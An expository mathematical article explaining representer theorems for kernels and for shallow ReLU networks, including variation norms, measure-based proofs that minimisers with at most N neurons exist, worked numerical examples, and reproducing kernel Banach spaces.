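# Representer theorems for neural networks: why finite networks minimise regularised fitting problems over function spaces

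## Fitting data with networks and with kernels

A representer theorem guarantees that a data-fitting problem over an infinite-dimensional space of functions has a solution built from finitely many simple pieces. A finite list of numbers therefore specifies that solution. The oldest examples, from around 1970, belong to the theory of splines (smooth curves fitted to data points) and of kernel methods, where each piece is a bump centred on a data point. Parhi (2020), in *A Banach Space Representer Theorem for Single-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describes how mathematicians later extended the term to a much wider family of problems. That family includes neural networks, where the pieces are neurons.

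Large trained networks often predict well on new data, even though they usually have enough parameters to fit their training examples in infinitely many ways, many of which would predict badly. One possible explanation is that keeping the weights small favours functions that predict well. A representer theorem for networks makes this explanation possible to check mathematically, because it describes the functions that minimise a combination of training error and weight size.

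### Neurons, losses and weight decay

A neuron is a function that maps an input vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ to $\rho(w^\top x - b)$, where $w$ is a weight vector, $b$ is a number called the bias, and $\rho$ is a fixed activation function. Here $\rho$ is almost always the ReLU, $\rho(t) = \max(0, t)$. The output depends on $x$ only through the number $w^\top x$, so it stays constant as $x$ moves in any direction perpendicular to $w$. Functions with this property are called ridge functions. The graph of a ReLU neuron resembles a sheet of paper with one straight fold. It is flat at zero on one side of the hyperplane $w^\top x = b$ and rises at a constant slope on the other.

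A shallow network adds up $K$ neurons, each with an output weight $v_k$:

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, \rho(w_k^\top x - b_k).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together, and $K$ is the width. The network has two layers of weights, the $w_k$ and the $v_k$, so its depth is 2. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next.

Training means choosing $\theta$ to match $N$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$. A loss function $\ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i))$ measures the mismatch on one example (the squared error $(y_i - f_\theta(x_i))^2$ is the usual choice for numerical labels), and the training loss is the sum over examples. A wide network can typically drive this sum to zero at many different settings of $\theta$, so the training loss alone does not single out an answer. The standard repair is a regulariser, a penalty $C(\theta)$ on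 the size of the parameters:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^N \ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) + \lambda\, C(\theta).$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ controls the trade-off between fit and size. Weight decay is the most common regulariser in practice, and for a shallow network it is $C(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_k \left(v_k^2 + \|w_k\|^2\right)$. Some implementations also penalise the biases. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023), a review of the theory for engineers, leaves them unpenalised, and most of the mathematical work does the same.

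### From parameters to functions

Weight decay is a statement about parameters, and parameters are a poor guide to what a network computes. The ReLU satisfies $\rho(\gamma t) = \gamma \rho(t)$ for every $\gamma > 0$, so one can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by $\gamma$, divide its output weight by $\gamma$, and leave the function exactly as it was. Take the function $4\rho(x)$ of one variable. With $v = 2$ and $w = 2$ it costs $\tfrac12(4 + 4) = 4$ in weight decay. With $v = 4$ and $w = 1$ it costs 8.5, and with $v = 400$ and $w = 0.01$ it costs about 80,000. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, start from this observation and draw the natural conclusion: charge each function the lowest price at which any parameters produce it. That price is the representation cost,

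$$R(f) = \inf\{\, C(\theta) : f_\theta = f \,\},$$

and the training problem becomes a problem about functions,

$$\min_f \; \sum_{i=1}^N \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda R(f).$$

The two problems have the same minimum value because, for any given function, the objective is smallest when the regularisation penalty is smallest.

The set of finite networks has holes, so a minimisation problem over it may have no solution, because better and better networks can converge to a function outside the set. For example, consider inputs in $[0,1]$ and a ReLU network of $K$ neurons whose kinks are spread evenly over that interval, where each neuron has input weight and output weight $1/\sqrt{K}$. Its weight decay penalty is $K \cdot \tfrac12 (1/K + 1/K) = 1$ for every $K$. As $K$ grows, the network approaches the curve $x^2/2$, but no finite ReLU network equals this curve, because a finite ReLU network in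 one variable is piecewise linear.

Ongie and Parhi extend $R$ from finite networks to their limits, and they call the set of all functions for which the extended $R$ is finite the native space. This space is large enough to contain a minimiser, but it also contains infinitely wide networks, and a minimiser could well be one of them.

### Norms, Hilbert spaces and Banach spaces

Most of the theory treats the penalty as a length, given by a norm or a seminorm. A norm assigns every function $f$ a length $\|f\| \ge 0$ such that only the zero function has length zero, $\|cf\| = |c|\,\|f\|$ for every constant $c$, and $\|f + g\| \le \|f\| + \|g\|$. A seminorm follows the same rules, except that some nonzero functions can also have length zero and so incur no penalty. A Banach space is a vector space with a norm in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit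 in the space.

A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product $\langle f, g\rangle$, a generalised dot product, through $\|f\|^2 = \langle f, f\rangle$. The inner product defines right angles and makes Pythagoras' theorem hold. For example, the plane is a Hilbert space when the point $(a, b)$ has its usual length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, and the points of length at most 1 form a disc. Under the length $|a| + |b|$, the plane is a Banach space but not a Hilbert space, and the points of length at most 1 form a diamond. Hilbert spaces of equal dimension are all copies of one another, as Ongie and Parhi note, whereas Banach spaces of equal dimension can differ in shape.

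Data fitting also requires that a small change of $f$ in norm produce only a small change in its value at each point, because the loss depends on the values $f(x_i)$. That is, for each $x$ there must be a constant $C_x$ with $|f(x)| \le C_x \|f\|$ for all $f$. The space of square-integrable functions lacks this property, because one can change a function at a single point without changing any integral. A Hilbert space of functions with this property is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a Banach space of functions with it is called a reproducing kernel Banach space (RKBS).

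### The theorem for kernels

A kernel $k(x, z)$ measures the similarity between two inputs. Two standard examples are the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - z\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ and the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\|x - z\|/\sigma)$. A kernel must be symmetric. It must also be positive definite, which means that for any points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the Gram matrix with entries $G_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$ satisfies $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j G_{ij} \ge 0$ for all real numbers $c_i$.

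Every such kernel generates an RKHS, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, build it in a few steps. Write $k(\cdot, z)$ for the function that gives each input its similarity to $z$. Take all finite sums $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, z_i)$, and define the inner product of $f$ with $g = \sum_j \beta_j k(\cdot, z'_j)$ as $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \beta_j k(z_i, z'_j)$. Then add the limits. Putting $g = k(\cdot, x)$ into the definition gives the reproducing property,

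$$\langle f, k(\cdot, x) \rangle = f(x).$$

Evaluating $f$ at a point is therefore the same as taking its inner product with one particular function, and the theorem depends on this equivalence.

**Theorem.** Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the RKHS of a kernel $k$. Let $L$ be any function of the $N$ values $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$, and let $g$ be strictly increasing. Then every $f \in \mathcal{H}$ that minimises $L(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)) + g(\|f\|)$ has the form

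$$f = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i\, k(\cdot, x_i).$$

**Proof.** Split $f$ into $f_S + v$, where $f_S$ is the orthogonal projection of $f$ onto the span of the $N$ functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$, and $v$ is at right angles to all of them. By the reproducing property, $f(x_i) = \langle f_S + v, k(\cdot, x_i)\rangle = \langle f_S, k(\cdot, x_i)\rangle = f_S(x_i)$. Deleting $v$ thus leaves every value on the training set unchanged, and with it $L$. By Pythagoras, $\|f\|^2 = \|f_S\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, so deleting $v$ lowers the penalty unless $v$ was already zero. A minimiser must have $v = 0$. ∎

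Before the theorem was proved, de Boor and Lynch (1966) recognised in *On splines and their minimum properties* that drawing a spline through data amounts to an orthogonal projection in a suitable Hilbert space. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the theorem for squared error or exact fitting, with penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$, in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (1971). Schölkopf and colleagues extended it, without assuming convexity, to an arbitrary loss, including one that couples different examples or takes the value infinity to enforce an exact fit, and to any strictly increasing function $g$ of the norm. They also point out that if $g$ is allowed to have flat stretches, some minimisers may fall outside the span, but if any minimiser exists, at least one lies inside it.

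Substituting the sum into the problem replaces the unknown function with $N$ unknown numbers $a_i$. With squared error and penalty $\lambda \|f\|^2$, the problem is to minimise $\|y - Ga\|^2 + \lambda\, a^\top G a$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $a = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} y$ when $G$ is invertible.

Two data points are enough to see all of this at work. Take the examples $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$ on the real line, and a Laplace kernel with $\sigma$ chosen so that similarity halves with every unit of distance: $k(x, z) = 2^{-|x - z|}$. The Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ elsewhere. To fit the data exactly, the coefficients must satisfy $a_1 + \tfrac12 a_2 = 3$ and $\tfrac12 a_1 + a_2 = 0$, so $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = -2$. The function of least norm through the two points is

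$$f^*(x) = 4 \cdot 2^{-|x|} - 2 \cdot 2^{-|x - 1|},$$

with squared norm $a^\top G a = 12$.

Adding a bump at $x = -1$, where there is no data, does not improve on $f^*$. The part of that bump orthogonal to the other two is $v(x) = 2^{-|x+1|} - \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-|x|}$. It vanishes at both 0 and 1, as the proof requires, and its squared norm is $\tfrac34$. So $f^* + cv$ fits the data for every $c$, but its squared norm is $12 + \tfrac34 c^2$, which is smallest when $c = 0$.

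Allowing some error at the data points changes the coefficients but not the form of the solution. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ the formula gives $a_1 = \tfrac94$ and $a_2 = -\tfrac34$, and the predictions at the two data points move from 3 and 0 to 1.875 and 0.375. The objective, squared error plus penalty, is 3.375 for this solution and 6 for the exact fit.

### Networks as measures

To set up a comparable problem for networks, one needs a space that holds networks of every width, including infinite width. The device is to describe a network by how it distributes output weight over all possible neurons. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, considers functions of the form

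$$f(x) = \int \rho(w^\top x - b)\, d\mu(w, b),$$

where $\mu$ is a signed measure: a rule that assigns to each region of the set of possible $(w, b)$ an amount of output weight, positive or negative. This is an integral representation of $f$.

A finite network is the special case in which $\mu$ concentrates on finitely many points. Write $\delta_{(w,b)}$ for the point mass, the measure that puts one unit of weight at $(w, b)$ and none anywhere else. If

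$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^K v_k\, \delta_{(w_k, b_k)},$$

the integral collapses to $\sum_k v_k\, \rho(w_k^\top x - b_k)$, which is the shallow network from before. The curve $x^2/2$ is a different case. On $[0,1]$ it equals $\int_0^1 \rho(x - b)\, db$, and here the measure spreads one unit of weight evenly over a continuum of biases, with no point masses anywhere.

The size of a measure is its total variation norm, the total mass with negative parts counted as positive. It equals the supremum of $\int g\, d\mu$ over continuous functions $g$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. For a finite network with distinct neurons, it is $\sum_k |v_k|$. The network $3\rho(x) - 2\rho(x - 1)$ has total variation 5, although its output weights add up to 1. The evenly spread measure that represents $x^2/2$ has total variation 1. The norm does not depend directly on the number of neurons, so ten thousand neurons with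 tiny output weights can have a smaller total variation than a single neuron.

The lengths of the input weights must be fixed, say at $\|w\| = 1$. Otherwise one could bring the norm towards zero without changing the function, by scaling the input weights up and the output weights down. For ReLU neurons the normalisation loses no functions, since the output weight can absorb the length of $w$. Different measures can also yield the same function. For example, the line $x$ equals $\rho(x) - \rho(-x)$, and it also equals the average of $\rho(x-1) - \rho(1-x)$ and $\rho(x+1) - \rho(-x-1)$. The variation norm of $f$ is therefore the smallest total variation over all measures that represent $f$. Bach shows that some measure attains it when the set of neurons is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

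The variation norm adds up absolute values, and it is tempting to ask what would happen if one added up squares. Bach works this out too. Fix a probability distribution $\tau$ over neurons, allow only measures with a density $p$ relative to $\tau$, and penalise $\int p^2\, d\tau$ where the total variation would be $\int |p|\, d\tau$. The result is an RKHS, with kernel

$$k(x, z) = \int \rho(w^\top x - b)\, \rho(w^\top z - b)\, d\tau(w, b).$$

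So the classical theorem applies, and $N$ kernel functions suffice, but these are not $N$ neurons. For one-dimensional inputs in $[0,1]$, with $w = 1$ and biases uniform on $[0,1]$, the integral equals $x^2 z/2 - x^3/6$ when $x \le z$. The kernel function is a smooth piecewise cubic in $x$, and representing just one takes a continuum of ReLU neurons.

Single neurons have too large a norm to belong to that space. The neuron $\rho(x - b_0)$ can be approximated using a density $p$ that equals $1/\varepsilon$ on an interval of length $\varepsilon$ around $b_0$ and zero elsewhere. The integral of $|p|$ is 1 for every $\varepsilon$, but the integral of $p^2$ is $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as the approximation improves. Bach states more generally that every neuron in the dictionary has variation norm at most 1, while the RKHS usually does not contain it. A theory whose solutions are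 finite networks therefore has to penalise absolute values instead of squares, and so give up the inner product.

### Why a finite network?

Losing the inner product matters because the proof of the kernel theorem used it at every step. The key fact, which Rosenberg (2018) identifies in lecture slides on the theorem, is that projecting a vector onto a subspace of a Hilbert space never makes it longer. This is false under the norm $|a| + |b|$ in the plane. Projecting the point $(1, 0)$ at right angles onto the line through the origin and $(2, 1)$ gives $(0.8, 0.4)$. The ordinary length falls from 1 to about 0.89, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.2. Removing the part of a function that does not affect its fit to the data may therefore raise the penalty.

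*Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that representer theorems in reproducing kernel Banach spaces hold only under extra structural conditions, and can fail even when the interpolation problem is well posed. Yet optimising over a space that is supposed to be the function space of neural networks ought to return neural networks, as *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* (2025) states.

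For shallow networks, Bach shows that if the objective depends on $f$ only through its values at $N$ points and the variation norm is bounded, some optimal function uses at most $N$ neurons. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove a version in which the biases range over the whole real line. The set of neurons is then no longer compact, which makes even the existence of a minimiser harder to prove. Their penalty is a seminorm defined through the Radon transform (which integrates a function over hyperplanes), and it does not penalise affine functions. For ReLU networks in $d$ dimensions, their solution has at most $N - (d + 1)$ neurons plus an affine function, provided no two different affine functions agree at all the data points.

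Like the kernel theorem, these results give a solution built from $N$ functions. With a kernel, the inputs $x_i$ alone determine those functions. The labels affect only the coefficients, which for squared error can be found by linear algebra. But with a network, as Bach emphasises, nobody knows in advance which $N$ neurons to use. Their directions and biases depend on the labels as well as the inputs, and finding them is a non-convex search that can be very hard.

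It is still surprising that the best function in such a large space is a network with no more neurons than there are examples. The space also contains $x^2/2$ and many other functions that need a continuum of neurons, and some of these have a penalty no larger than that of a single neuron. The penalty does not include the number of neurons, and no projection is available to reduce the solution to a finite network.

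## Why a minimiser with finitely many neurons exists

The proof for networks uses the shape of the norm ball where the proof for kernels uses projection. A norm ball is the set of points whose norm is at most some fixed number. When the norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, the ball is a diamond in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions. Its corners lie on the axes, where every coordinate but one is zero. A problem with few data points always has a minimiser at a corner, or on an edge or face with few corners. In the space of measures, the corners are single neurons.

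### Two data points and three candidate neurons

Suppose a network in one variable may use only the neurons $\rho(x)$, $\rho(x-1)$ and $\rho(x-2)$, with output weights $a_1, a_2, a_3$, and must pass exactly through the points $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$. This gives two equations:

$$2a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad 3a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3 = 3.$$

Their solutions form the line $(a_1,\; 1 - 2a_1,\; 1 + a_1)$. The sum of absolute values along this line, $|a_1| + |1 - 2a_1| + |1 + a_1|$, equals 2 when $a_1$ is between $0$ and $\tfrac12$ and is larger everywhere else. The minimisers therefore form the segment from $(0, 1, 1)$ to $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac32)$.

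Points inside the segment, such as $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac54)$, use all three neurons, but each endpoint uses only two. This is because the line of exact fits meets the octahedron of radius 2 in a segment that crosses the triangular face with corners $(2,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$. The segment's endpoints lie on edges of this face, and a point on an edge is a mixture of two corners. For instance, the endpoint $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac32)$ is one quarter of $(2,0,0)$ plus three quarters of $(0,0,2)$.

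With a thousand candidate neurons and the same two data points, some minimiser would still use at most two neurons. Boyer, Chambolle and colleagues (2018) state in *Convex Regularization and Representer Theorems* that, in general, when the penalty is the sum of absolute values, some solution has at most as many nonzero entries as there are measurements, whatever function measures the misfit. The theorem for networks extends this to infinitely many candidate neurons.

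### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Omega$ be a compact set of neurons, that is, of pairs $(w, b)$. Write $\|\mu\|$ for the total variation norm of a measure $\mu$ on $\Omega$, and $\Phi\mu$ for the list of its $N$ predictions at the training inputs:

$$\Phi\mu = \left( \int \rho(w^\top x_1 - b)\, d\mu, \;\dots,\; \int \rho(w^\top x_N - b)\, d\mu \right).$$

Each prediction is linear in $\mu$, and for the purposes of the proof it is simply a measurement of $\mu$.

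**Theorem.** Let $L$ be a loss on $\mathbb{R}^N$ that is bounded below, lower semicontinuous, and finite for the predictions of at least one measure. Then for every $\lambda > 0$ the problem

$$\min_\mu \; L(\Phi\mu) + \lambda \|\mu\|$$

has a solution of the form $\sum_{k=1}^K v_k\, \delta_{(w_k, b_k)}$ with $K \le N$.

Lower semicontinuity means that the loss at a limit never exceeds the limit of the losses. Every continuous loss has this property, and so does the loss that is zero for an exact fit and infinite otherwise.

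**Proof.** *A minimiser exists.* Take a sequence of measures whose objective values approach the infimum. Because $L$ is bounded below, their norms stay below some number $R$. In infinite dimensions, a bounded sequence need not have a subsequence that converges in norm. For example, the finite networks that approached $x^2/2$ in the previous section use $K$ point masses of weight $1/K$, and these stay at total variation distance 2 from the evenly spread measure for every $K$.

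A weaker kind of convergence, called weak-star convergence, solves the problem. A sequence $\mu_n$ converges weak-star to $\mu$ if $\int g\, d\mu_n$ converges to $\int g\, d\mu$ for every continuous function $g$ on $\Omega$. The $K$ point masses do converge to the evenly spread measure in this sense. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, every sequence of measures with norms at most $R$ has a weak-star convergent subsequence. Let $\hat\mu$ be the limit. For each training input, $\rho(w^\top x_i - b)$ is a continuous function of $(w, b)$, so the predictions converge to those of $\hat\mu$. The norm can drop in a weak-star limit but cannot rise, so $\hat\mu$ attains the infimum.

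*The minimisers with these predictions have an extreme point.* Let $\hat y = \Phi\hat\mu$, and let $m$ be the smallest norm of any measure with predictions $\hat y$. A measure with these predictions and norm $m$ has the same loss as $\hat\mu$ and no larger a penalty, so it is a minimiser too. All such measures form the set

$$S = \{\mu : \Phi\mu = \hat y,\ \|\mu\| \le m\}.$$

If $m = 0$, the network with no neurons is a solution. Otherwise, we take an extreme point $\mu$ of $S$, which exists by the Krein–Milman theorem because $S$ is convex and weak-star compact. $S$ is convex because a mixture of two of its members has the same predictions and a norm of at most $m$. The loss does not need to be convex, because it no longer appears in the problem.

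*The extreme point lies on a face of dimension at most $N - 1$.* Let $B$ be the ball of all measures with norm at most $m$. Let $T$ be the set of directions $\nu$ in which $\mu$ can move both forwards and backwards without leaving $B$, meaning that $\mu + \varepsilon\nu$ and $\mu - \varepsilon\nu$ both belong to $B$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Then $T$ is a vector space, and its dimension is that of the face of $B$ around $\mu$. On the octahedron, this dimension is zero at a corner, one along an edge and two inside a triangular face.

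If a direction $\nu$ in $T$ leaves every prediction unchanged, then $\mu + \varepsilon\nu$ and $\mu - \varepsilon\nu$ both belong to $S$, with $\mu$ halfway between them. Since $\mu$ is extreme, $\nu$ must be zero. Different directions in $T$ therefore change the predictions differently, so $T$ has at most $N$ dimensions.

Suppose $T$ had exactly $N$ dimensions. Then some $\nu$ in $T$ would satisfy $\Phi\nu = \hat y$. For small $\varepsilon$, the measure $(\mu + \varepsilon\nu)/(1 + \varepsilon)$ would have predictions $\hat y$ and norm at most $m/(1+\varepsilon)$. That is impossible, because $m$ is the smallest norm of any measure with these predictions. So $T$ has at most $N - 1$ dimensions.

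*The extreme point is a mixture of at most $N$ corners of the ball.* Carathéodory's theorem states that every point of a compact convex set of dimension $n$ is a mixture of at most $n + 1$ of its extreme points. The face containing $\mu$ has dimension at most $N - 1$, so $\mu$ is a mixture of at most $N$ extreme points of that face, which are also extreme points of $B$.

*The corners are single neurons.* Take a measure of norm $m$ that is not a single point mass. One can cut $\Omega$ into two parts that carry total variation $\alpha$ and $m - \alpha$, both positive. Scale each piece of the measure up to norm $m$. The original measure is a mixture of these two scaled pieces, with shares $\alpha/m$ and $1 - \alpha/m$, so it is not extreme. The only candidates left are the signed point masses $\pm m\,\delta_{(w,b)}$, and a mixture of at most $N$ of these is a network with at most $N$ neurons.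 ∎

*On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization* (Boyer, Chambolle and colleagues, 2018) gives the step that lowers the dimension from $N$ to $N - 1$. An older theorem of Dubins and Klee, which describes the extreme points of any slice through a convex set, would allow $N + 1$ neurons. The improvement is possible because the norm is already minimal, so the slice only touches the ball.

### Fewer neurons, or more than necessary

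If we allow every neuron $\rho(x - b)$ with a bias between 0 and 3 in the example with two data points, the smallest total variation is still 2. The minimisers are now all the nonnegative measures on $[0, 2]$ with total weight 2 and average bias $\tfrac32$. One minimiser spreads its weight evenly over the biases from 1 to 2, which makes it an infinitely wide network. The extreme points of this set have at most two point masses, consistent with the theorem. The single neuron $2\rho(x - \tfrac32)$ is one such extreme point.

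The bound can be nearly tight even when far fewer point masses would fit the data. Duval (2020), in *An Epigraphical Approach to the Representer Theorem*, gives an example with measures on a circle of length 1, where the data are Fourier coefficients (averages against sines and cosines). The example uses all frequencies up to 10, which gives 21 measurements, and the data come from two point masses of weight $+1$ and $-1$ at a distance of 0.02. This pair has total variation 2, but the unique minimiser has 20 point masses and total variation $2\sin(0.2\pi) \approx 1.18$. Laurent Condat had observed this pattern, and Duval proved it.

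The theorem guarantees only that the number of neurons need not exceed the number of examples, which is much weaker than guaranteeing the fewest possible neurons. In Duval's setting, if the measures must be nonnegative, then whenever 21 measurements have a solution, they have one with at most 11 point masses.

### What earlier versions assumed

The argument is much older than its use for neural networks. According to Boyer and colleagues, mathematicians have studied the recovery of measures from finitely many integrals since at least the 1940s. They credit the first representer theorem of this kind to S. Zuhovickii, who showed in 1948 that among the measures that match $N$ given integrals, some measure of least total variation consists of at most $N$ point masses. In *Spline Solutions to L1 Extremal Problems in One and Several Variables* (1975), Fisher and Jerome proved that every extreme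 point of the solution set has this form. These extreme points determine the entire set, because a compact convex set is the closed convex hull of its extreme points (the Krein–Milman theorem). Fisher and Jerome also covered penalties of the form $\|Lu\|$, where $L$ is a differential operator, and the solutions are then splines. Duval restates the result for measures on a compact domain and continuous measurement functions, the same conditions as in the proof above.

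Rosset, Swirszcz, Srebro and Zhu brought the idea into machine learning with *ℓ1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* (2007). They replaced the sum of absolute values with a measure over a possibly uncountable set of features and showed that sparse solutions still exist.

Two groups then independently generalised the argument beyond measures. Boyer and colleagues allow any convex penalty on any vector space, with mild conditions on the penalty's level sets. However, they assume that a minimiser exists, and their conclusion applies only if the solution set has an extreme point or at least a face of finite dimension. Neither condition always holds. For example, they consider minimising $\int |u|$ over integrable functions on $[0,1]$, subject to $\int u = 1$. Every nonnegative function with integral 1 is a solution, and each is the average of two different solutions, so the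 solution set has no extreme point. Similarly, a network problem over a space that contained densities but no point masses would have infinitely wide solutions and no finite ones.

Bredies and Carioni (2019), in *Sparsity of solutions for variational inverse problems with finite-dimensional data*, prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. Their penalty is a lower semicontinuous seminorm whose balls are compact when elements whose difference has zero penalty are treated as the same. Their loss is convex, lower semicontinuous and coercive (its sublevel sets are compact). They prove that a minimiser exists and that at least one minimiser is a finite combination of extreme points.

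Their proof takes place mostly in $\mathbb{R}^N$, which makes it easier to picture. The prediction vectors that measures of norm at most 1 can produce form a compact convex set, and each of its extreme points is the prediction vector of a single neuron, up to sign. In the example with biases between 0 and 3, this set is a parallelogram with corners $\pm(2, 3)$, from the neuron with bias 0, and $\pm(0, 1)$, from the neuron with bias 2. Dividing the labels $(1, 3)$ by the optimal norm 2 gives the point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$, which lies a quarter of the way along the edge from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$. The point is therefore $\tfrac34(0, 1) + \tfrac14(2, 3)$. Multiplying by 2 gives weight $\tfrac32$ at bias 2 and weight $\tfrac12$ at bias 0, which is one of the two-neuron solutions found earlier.

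The line through that edge also shows that no better solution exists. Every exact fit satisfies $f(3) - f(2) = 2$. A neuron of unit weight contributes

$$g(b) = \rho(3 - b) - \rho(2 - b)$$

to this difference, which equals 1 for biases from 0 to 2 and then falls to 0 at bias 3. The total weight must therefore be at least 2, and a minimiser can use only those neurons for which $g$ reaches its maximum. In general, $g$ is a combination of $N$ functions of the neuron, one for each example.

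When a penalty is zero on some functions, both abstract theorems lower the bound on the number of neurons by the number of independent measurements those functions can match by themselves. If affine functions in $d$ dimensions are unpenalised and the data determine them uniquely, that number is $d + 1$, which gives Parhi and Nowak's bound of $N - (d+1)$.

### When the set of neurons is not compact

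Compactness of the parameter set is easy to overlook, but without it there may be no minimiser at all. Allow the neurons $\rho(x - b)$ with any real bias, and ask for a function that equals 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The network

$$\tfrac1n\, \rho(x + n) - \tfrac1n\, \rho(x)$$

does this exactly, with total variation $2/n$. The infimum is therefore zero. But the only measure with norm zero is the zero measure, which does not fit the data.

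The balls of measures are still weak-star compact here, provided the test functions $g$ are the continuous functions that vanish at infinity. However, the predictions do not converge to the prediction of the weak-star limit. As $n$ grows, the weight $1/n$ moves to bias $-n$, where the neuron's output is large enough to keep the prediction at 1. The weak-star limit is the zero measure, which predicts 0. The two predictions differ because $\rho(x_i - b)$ grows without bound as $b$ goes to $-\infty$, so it is not an admissible test function.

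There are several ways to repair this. Bach restricts attention to a compact set of neurons. Parhi and Nowak leave affine functions unpenalised, so the constant function 1 has zero penalty and is itself a minimiser. One can also multiply each neuron by a factor that shrinks as its parameters grow. With the factor $1/(1 + b^2)$, producing $\tfrac1n\rho(x + n)$ takes an output weight of $(1 + n^2)/n$, which grows with $n$, so using more distant biases no longer reduces the penalty.

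### The same integrals with a squared penalty

The existence of a minimiser with finitely many neurons depends very little on the neurons themselves. Changing only the norm, while keeping the same integral representation, changes the outcome.

Bach's squared penalty $\int p^2\, d\tau$, where $p$ is the density relative to a fixed distribution $\tau$ over neurons, produces an RKHS with a round ball. Boyer and colleagues point out that their theorem becomes trivial for round balls, because every point on the boundary is extreme. Any function could then be a mixture of at most $N$ extreme points.

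The projection argument for kernels does apply, and it gives the minimiser explicitly. Each prediction is the inner product of $p$ with $\rho(w^\top x_i - b)$, considered as a function of $(w, b)$, so the optimal density is a combination of these $N$ functions:

$$p(w, b) = \sum_{i=1}^N c_i\, \rho(w^\top x_i - b).$$

A neuron gets zero weight only if it is inactive at every training input with a nonzero $c_i$, or if the terms happen to cancel. In general, the solution uses a continuum of neurons.

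For the data points $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, with biases uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, solving the two equations gives $c_1 = -\tfrac{27}{4}$ and $c_2 = \tfrac92$. The density rises linearly from 0 at bias 0 to 4.5 at bias 2, then falls to 0 at bias 3, so every neuron with a bias strictly between 0 and 3 has positive weight. The total variation of this solution is 2.25, compared with 2 for the single neuron $2\rho(x - \tfrac32)$.

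The same thing happens with only three candidates. Minimising $a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2$ along the line of exact fits gives $(\tfrac16, \tfrac23, \tfrac76)$. This point also minimises the sum of absolute values, but it lies inside the segment of minimisers and uses all three neurons. The sum of squares doesn't favour zero coefficients because its level sets are spheres, which have no corners or edges.

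### Reproducing kernel Banach spaces

The theorem so far concerns measures, while the fitting problem concerns functions. In *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2023), Bartolucci, De Vito, Rosasco and Vigogna connect the two. Felipe-Sosa (2026), in *Generalized Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, summarises and extends their framework. A Banach space of functions is an RKBS exactly when there is another Banach space $\mathcal{F}$, the feature space, and a map $\phi$ that sends each input $x$ to a continuous linear functional on $\mathcal{F}$, such that the functions in the space are

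$$f_\mu(x) = \langle \phi(x), \mu \rangle, \qquad \mu \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|f\| = \inf\{\, \|\mu\|_{\mathcal{F}} : f_\mu = f \,\}.$$

Every RKBS has this form, because we can take the space itself as $\mathcal{F}$ and evaluation at $x$ as $\phi(x)$. Conversely, every space of this form is an RKBS. Every $\mu$ that represents $f$ satisfies $|f(x)| \le \|\phi(x)\|\, \|\mu\|$, and taking the infimum over $\mu$ gives $|f(x)| \le \|\phi(x)\|\, \|f\|$, which is the continuity that an RKBS requires.

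For shallow networks, $\mathcal{F}$ is the space of measures on all pairs $(w, b)$, and $\phi(x)$ integrates $\rho(w^\top x - b)\,\beta(w, b)$ against the measure. The factor $\beta$ makes the product vanish at infinity, so the parameter set need not be compact. The norm of $f$ is a variation norm for the neurons multiplied by $\beta$. The fitting problems over functions and over measures have the same infimum, and any minimising measure yields a minimising function. The extreme-point theorem for measures therefore gives a minimising function that is a network with at most $N$ neurons.

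The theorem of Bredies and Carioni gives at least one solution of the training problem that is a finite network, but not every solution is one. The evenly spread measure in the example above is a minimiser that is not a finite combination of neurons. Felipe-Sosa therefore overstates the result by describing the solutions as lying among finite networks. Felipe-Sosa also calls the set of these networks a finite-dimensional subspace, which is true only if the neurons are fixed in advance. If they can vary, the sum of two networks with $N$ neurons each can have $2N$ neurons, so the set is not a vector space.

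Despite the name, the definition of an RKBS does not mention a kernel. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* supplies one by pairing the space of functions of $x$ with a second space of functions of the neuron $(w,b)$. The kernel is $\rho(w^\top x - b)\,\beta(w,b)$, which takes an input and a neuron as its arguments, whereas the kernel of an RKHS takes two inputs. Integrating the kernel over neurons gives the functions in the first space, and integrating it over inputs gives those in the second. The function $g(b)$ that we used to prove optimality in the example belongs to the second space, since it is the difference between a neuron's outputs at the inputs 3 and 2. The second space is also a predual of the first, meaning that the first space is its dual. The existence step of the proof needs a predual because it uses weak-star convergence, which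 is defined only on a dual space.

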